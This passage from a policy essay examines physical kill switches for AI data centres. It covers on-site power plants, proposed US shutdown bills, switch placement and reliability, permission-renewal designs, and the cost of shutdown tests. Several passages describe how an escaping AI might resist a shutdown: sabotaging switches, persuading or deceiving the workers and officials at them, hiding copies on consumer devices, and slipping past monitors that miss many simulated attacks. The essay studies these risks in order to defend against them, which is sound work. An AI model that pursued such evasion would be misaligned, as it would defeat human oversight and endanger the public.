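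*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes shutting down an AI system confined to data centers as "relatively technically straightforward" in an appendix on emergencies. That is true when the operator cooperates and its software still works. The appendix doesn't discuss on-site power or who would act if the operator refused. For an AI that has spread to personal computers, it lists shutting down parts of the electrical grid as one of the last resorts. That would cut power to nearby homes but not to an off-grid campus like Frontier.

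The broadest proposal, from Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (May 2026), is for all large-scale power generation to keep a rapid shutdown that people operate physically and that nobody can bypass by a cyberattack alone. Two people would have to authenticate themselves in person before a restart. Read literally, this covers the gas plants at the largest AI campuses, but it does not mention the batteries and diesel generators that would take over when those plants stopped.

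Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes by severity. The mildest covers measures up to the shutdown of a single facility. The most severe includes shutting down power infrastructure, which could harm billions of people by disrupting food, water and medical care. It would need approval at the highest political level. Stopping a private plant that serves only one campus takes no electricity from the public, so it belongs with the mildest measures, and a much more junior official could reasonably have the authority to order it.

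Governments could also require a safety review before a developer builds private generation for AI. Ireland's energy regulator already makes new data centers provide generating capacity as a condition of connecting to the grid, and a similar condition could require a shutdown control on those generators. Terms can also depend on what a customer's computers do. Hydro-Québec, a Canadian utility, has a special rate for cryptocurrency miners and can make them cut their demand to 5% of its recent peak on two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. Both examples depend on a grid connection, so a government would need a different law for a site without one.

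### The bills in Congress

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a shutdown bill on July 23, 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users and shut it down. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that each cost more than $100 million in computing to develop. The secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown after certain incidents, such as a model sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitor, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or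 $100 million in damage.

The order would stay in force during an appeal, unlike New York's refusal to renew Greenidge's air permit. The department would also have to verify that the company had obeyed, by inspecting the site if necessary. Alberta's regulator had to improvise that step when Link Global failed to confirm that its generators were off.

A company that defied an order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day. SemiAnalysis's high estimate is that an AI developer earns $100 billion a year from each gigawatt of computers, or about $274 million a day. At that rate, the maximum fine would equal a day's revenue from only 73 MW. The bill also lets the attorney general sue, and a court order would probably worry a large company more than the fine.

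The bill does not mention electricity, generators or batteries. A company could meet its duty with software alone, even though one of the incidents that would justify an order is a model interfering with its own shutdown. The secretary would write the detailed rules and might be able to require a physical control as part of the "technical capability". But the duty falls on AI companies, so it would not cover VoltaGrid, which is to run the engines at Frontier, or Vantage, which is to run the buildings.

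A sudden power cut could also conflict with the bill's requirement that the company preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and records of its activity. The weights would survive on storage drives, but anything held only in the servers' working memory would be lost, possibly including evidence of what the model had been doing.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day with a bipartisan group, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill's July version would let the commerce secretary suspend the training, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even if it had not yet done harm. A provisional order could last 45 days, and anyone who willfully violated an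 order could go to prison for up to ten years.

The order would also bind anyone else taking part in the suspended activity. That could plausibly include a data center operator that kept the servers on and, on an aggressive reading, might include the company running the generators. But the July version did not explicitly require anyone to prepare a means of shutdown in advance.

Two more proposals followed in the autumn. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and then a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these with a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce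 Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

None of the three appears to require anyone to physically stop computers, and none is law. The SAFE AI Act draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, a little like the inspectors the NRC stations at nuclear plants. They could quickly tell officials whether a company was obeying an order, but they would probably work where the models are developed, perhaps a thousand miles from the power plant. The British amendment, by contrast, would have required data center operators to install a shutdown mechanism and rehearse using it.

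### Where to put the switch

*Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026), a review of energy storage, argues that a UPS for AI should be able to cover long periods as well as short ones. If developers follow that advice, waiting for the batteries to run down will become a less practical way to finish a shutdown.

One design puts a switch on every supply, including the grid connection, the gas plant, the diesel generators and the batteries, and every switch has to work. If each switch develops a hidden fault once every 50 years on average and staff test it once a year, a fault goes unnoticed for about six months on average. At any given moment, there is therefore roughly a 1% chance that a switch will not open (one fiftieth times one half). With four supplies, the chance that at least one keeps feeding the site is about 4%. Testing every month would cut that to about 0.3%.

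The other design puts the switches close to the computers, after the point where all the power sources meet. Opening the breakers between the UPS and the server racks stops the computers no matter where the electricity comes from. The lights, fire protection and cooling can stay on, and the generators can slow down normally.

But a large campus needs many of these breakers. If Abilene has 32 data halls, and each has one main breaker with a 1% chance of failing to open, the chance that at least one hall stays on is about 28%. Two breakers in series, either of which can cut off the hall, would reduce that chance to well under 1%. These figures assume that faults are independent, but a software error or a bad batch of parts could disable many breakers at once. Using a different design for each breaker in a pair would reduce that risk.

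A grid-connected campus should not drop its whole load at once, because the disturbance could disconnect other customers from the grid, as apparently happened in northern Virginia in July 2026. Switching off 1,000 MW in blocks of 100 MW, a minute apart, would take nine minutes, a delay that would be worth accepting in most emergencies.

### Commands and permissions

The switches could open on command, as with an emergency power-off button, or stay closed only while someone outside the site keeps renewing a permission. Industrial engineers use both approaches, and often prefer equipment that goes to its safe state when a wire breaks or the power fails. In many emergency valves, for example, air pressure holds the valve open and a spring closes it if the pressure is lost.

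| | Opens on command | Needs renewed permission |
|---|---|---|
| What stops the computers | A signal arrives | No renewal arrives |
| If the communication link fails | The computers keep running | The computers stop when the permission expires |
| Delay after officials decide | Seconds, if the signal gets through | Up to the full length of the permission |
| Main weakness | Someone can block the signal | The site may shut down by mistake |

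Renewed permission is particularly useful at an off-grid site, where no utility has a breaker to open. Officials could shut down the site without its cooperation, as long as the operator had not tampered with the switch. Inspectors would have to check for tampering, and an operator could still bypass the switch later, but this would take deliberate work and leave evidence of a crime if the law made it one.

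If the permission lasts 24 hours and officials stop renewing it at a random moment, the computers will run for another 12 hours on average. A five-minute permission would stop them much sooner, but then even a short communications failure could shut the site down. Three independent links would reduce that risk. If each is down for about nine hours a year, and the site stops only when at least two are down at once, accidental overlaps would total about a minute and a half a year.

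A sensible design might combine a daily permission with a command that takes effect immediately. Officials would normally use the command, but if an intruder, an AI model or an uncooperative operator blocked it, the permission would still run out.

Similar ideas exist for chips and software. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that would run only with a valid license. Licensing would work regardless of the chips' power source, but it would require hardware changes, and the think tank says current versions would need better protection against tampering. At OpenAI, staff alerted to a dangerous agent must pause it unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Gruetzemacher recommends that automatic shutdowns also default to stopping, so the mechanism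 should disconnect if it is itself compromised.

### Keeping the computers off

A data center's equipment is designed to restore power, and many servers turn themselves on when electricity returns. A shutdown control would have to override both and stay off until someone reset it by hand. Power engineers already use relays that lock out a circuit after a serious fault until they are manually reset.

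People also restart systems by accident. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay 16 hours after release because users had taught it to post offensive messages. About a week later, staff accidentally put it back online during a test, as Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* recounts. Requiring two people at the site to approve a restart, as Gruetzemacher proposes, would make such mistakes less likely. Gruetzemacher also suggests that data centers have a "safe mode" in which staff could start and examine the machines before returning them to normal service.

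The shutdown control should not run on the data center's own network, because anyone who had taken over that network could disable it. The safety instrumented systems used in industrial plants are a useful model. Such a system has its own separate sensors, controllers and valves, and it shuts down a process when, for example, the pressure gets too high. Ideally, it works even if the plant's main control computers have failed or sent the wrong instructions.

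A safety system designed to be separate from other controls may still be open to attack in practice. In 2017, attackers placed malware called Triton on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The plant shut down when the controllers detected a fault, and investigators then found the malware. The attack shows that intruders will target safety systems, and why it helps if a faulty safety system stops the plant. For a data center, simple electrical relays would be harder to attack than a programmable computer, but any permission sent from outside would still need a link and something to check that the message is genuine.

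### What a test would cost

Operators already test that their backup supplies start when the grid fails. A shutdown test would instead check that all the computers lose power and stay off.

SemiAnalysis puts revenue at $100 billion a year per gigawatt, so a one-hour shutdown would lose about $11.4 million in revenue for each gigawatt. Thomas estimates that a data center owner renting out its machines earns $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt, which puts the loss at a little over $1 million. The table uses $11 billion for the lower estimate.

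| What goes dark for an hour | Computer power | Cost to an AI developer | Cost to a data center owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hall at Abilene | 26 MW | $300,000 | $33,000 |
| The Abilene campus | 824 MW | $9.4 million | $1 million |
| A 1 GW campus | 1,000 MW | $11.4 million | $1.3 million |

When the hour was over, staff would bring the computers back in stages and check for failures. If that took another five hours with no revenue, a test at a 1 GW campus would cost an AI developer about $68 million, which is still less than 0.1% of a year's revenue from the site.

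Staff could make testing cheaper by shutting down one hall at a time during maintenance, when its servers are off anyway. This would check the switches but could miss a power source that only matters when the whole site shuts down. The best time for a complete test is before the first customers arrive, when an hour without power costs almost nothing. After that, a full test every few years and frequent tests of single halls might be a reasonable compromise.

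Customers' contracts would have to allow for the tests. If an operator promises 99.999% uptime, a single one-hour test would use up more than 11 years of the permitted outage. A false shutdown would use up as much as a test of the same length, and the operator could not choose when it happened.

### Whether physical controls make a takeover harder

To escape human control, an AI system would need to keep running. Taking control of software might be enough if that also secured its electricity. But if people outside its reach could cut the power, it would also have to obtain fuel, keep machines working, and persuade, deceive or replace the people who ran them. Each of these steps takes time and can fail, and people might notice the attempt.

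An off-grid power plant would give such a system only partial protection. At Frontier, the system would still need Energy Transfer to keep the gas flowing, VoltaGrid's mechanics to change oil and overhaul engines, and suppliers to deliver parts. If the mechanics stayed away, the engines would probably start shutting down within months. If the site had good physical controls, the system would also need someone to keep renewing the permission or to disable the switch.

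The benefit depends on how independent these obstacles are. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of defeating the software controls, a 50% chance of securing fuel and a 50% chance of winning over the people at the switch. If the chances are independent, it would succeed at all three about 23% of the time. But a system that could manipulate people very well might solve all three problems in the same way, and the physical controls would then add much less. (The percentages only illustrate the argument. Nobody has measured them.)

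Gruetzemacher also argues that an AI system would be less certain a takeover would succeed if it expected people to cut the power, so it might delay or never try. This deterrent has to be believable, which is why Gruetzemacher wants governments to prepare society for the side effects of a shutdown. An official who expects a shutdown to cause a disaster will hesitate to order it, and the AI could predict that.

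Deterrence could also backfire. A system that decided to wait might use the time to spread copies of itself or win allies, and could be harder to stop when it acted. Waiting would still give people time to notice something wrong, if someone was monitoring the system.

### Objections and replies

Cutting the power at one site does not stop a copy of an AI running at another. Barnett and colleagues doubt that anyone could shut down an AI that had spread widely across personal computers. Gruetzemacher describes a system that hides pieces of itself on consumer devices, along with a program that reads the news and reassembles the pieces when the emergency appears to be over.

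A power cut would therefore be most useful early on, when a system has escaped its operators' control but still depends on a few known data centers. It could still help later, since a copy on scattered devices would run slowly, and a model confined to a small site like Link Global's would have a few hundred servers instead of tens of thousands. A cut would not be enough by itself in either case, and officials would have to search for copies before letting the large sites restart.

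An AI might persuade or pay workers not to press the shutdown button. If the site instead shuts down unless officials regularly renew its permission to run, workers could keep it running only by sabotaging the switch. But the AI might deceive the officials, which could be easy if they had approved hundreds of renewals in a row without a problem. The officials would need a source of information that the AI didn't control, and probably a rule against communicating with it.

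Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an off switch is enough only if people recognize the danger in time, identify the systems responsible and stop them without doing greater harm. Current monitoring is far from reliable. In a test reported by Axios, Anthropic ran its monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitor missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in every run.

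The people in charge might hesitate to shut down an AI even after a clear warning. Second Thoughts points out that a shutdown would immediately hurt specific customers and shareholders, while the benefit would be an averted disaster that skeptics could say was never coming. NASA's managers launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 despite warnings about the cold. The essay proposes an independent body with clear criteria and regular rehearsals, similar to the safety officer who can destroy a rocket that goes off course. That would help with hesitation, but even a better switch won't help if nobody has noticed the danger.

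The shutdown control could also be abused. A government could use it to punish a company it disliked or silence a service its opponents used. Hackers could hold a campus to ransom, because each day without power might cost an AI developer $274 million per gigawatt. Barnett and Scher also raise the possibility that a misaligned AI would use an off switch to shut down other AI systems.

One protection is to divide the authority among three bodies, such as a safety agency, a court and a technical inspectorate, and let the site run as long as any two of them renew its permission. No single body could then shut the site down, and one that an AI or a company had captured could not keep it running by itself. Shutdown would be slower, because two bodies would have to agree to it. Published criteria, automatic records and a quick review afterward would also discourage misuse, though a determined government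 could ignore them.

**Harm to other users.** A data center that runs AI models may also run hospital records or payment systems in the next hall. The U.S. House of Representatives' bill would make the secretary consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure and whether to require a way to move operations to a backup system. If each hall has its own switch, and the operator keeps essential services out of the halls that run the most capable models, officials can stop the models without shutting down those services. They would need an accurate list of what runs in each hall before an emergency, and the operator would have to update it whenever it moved a customer.
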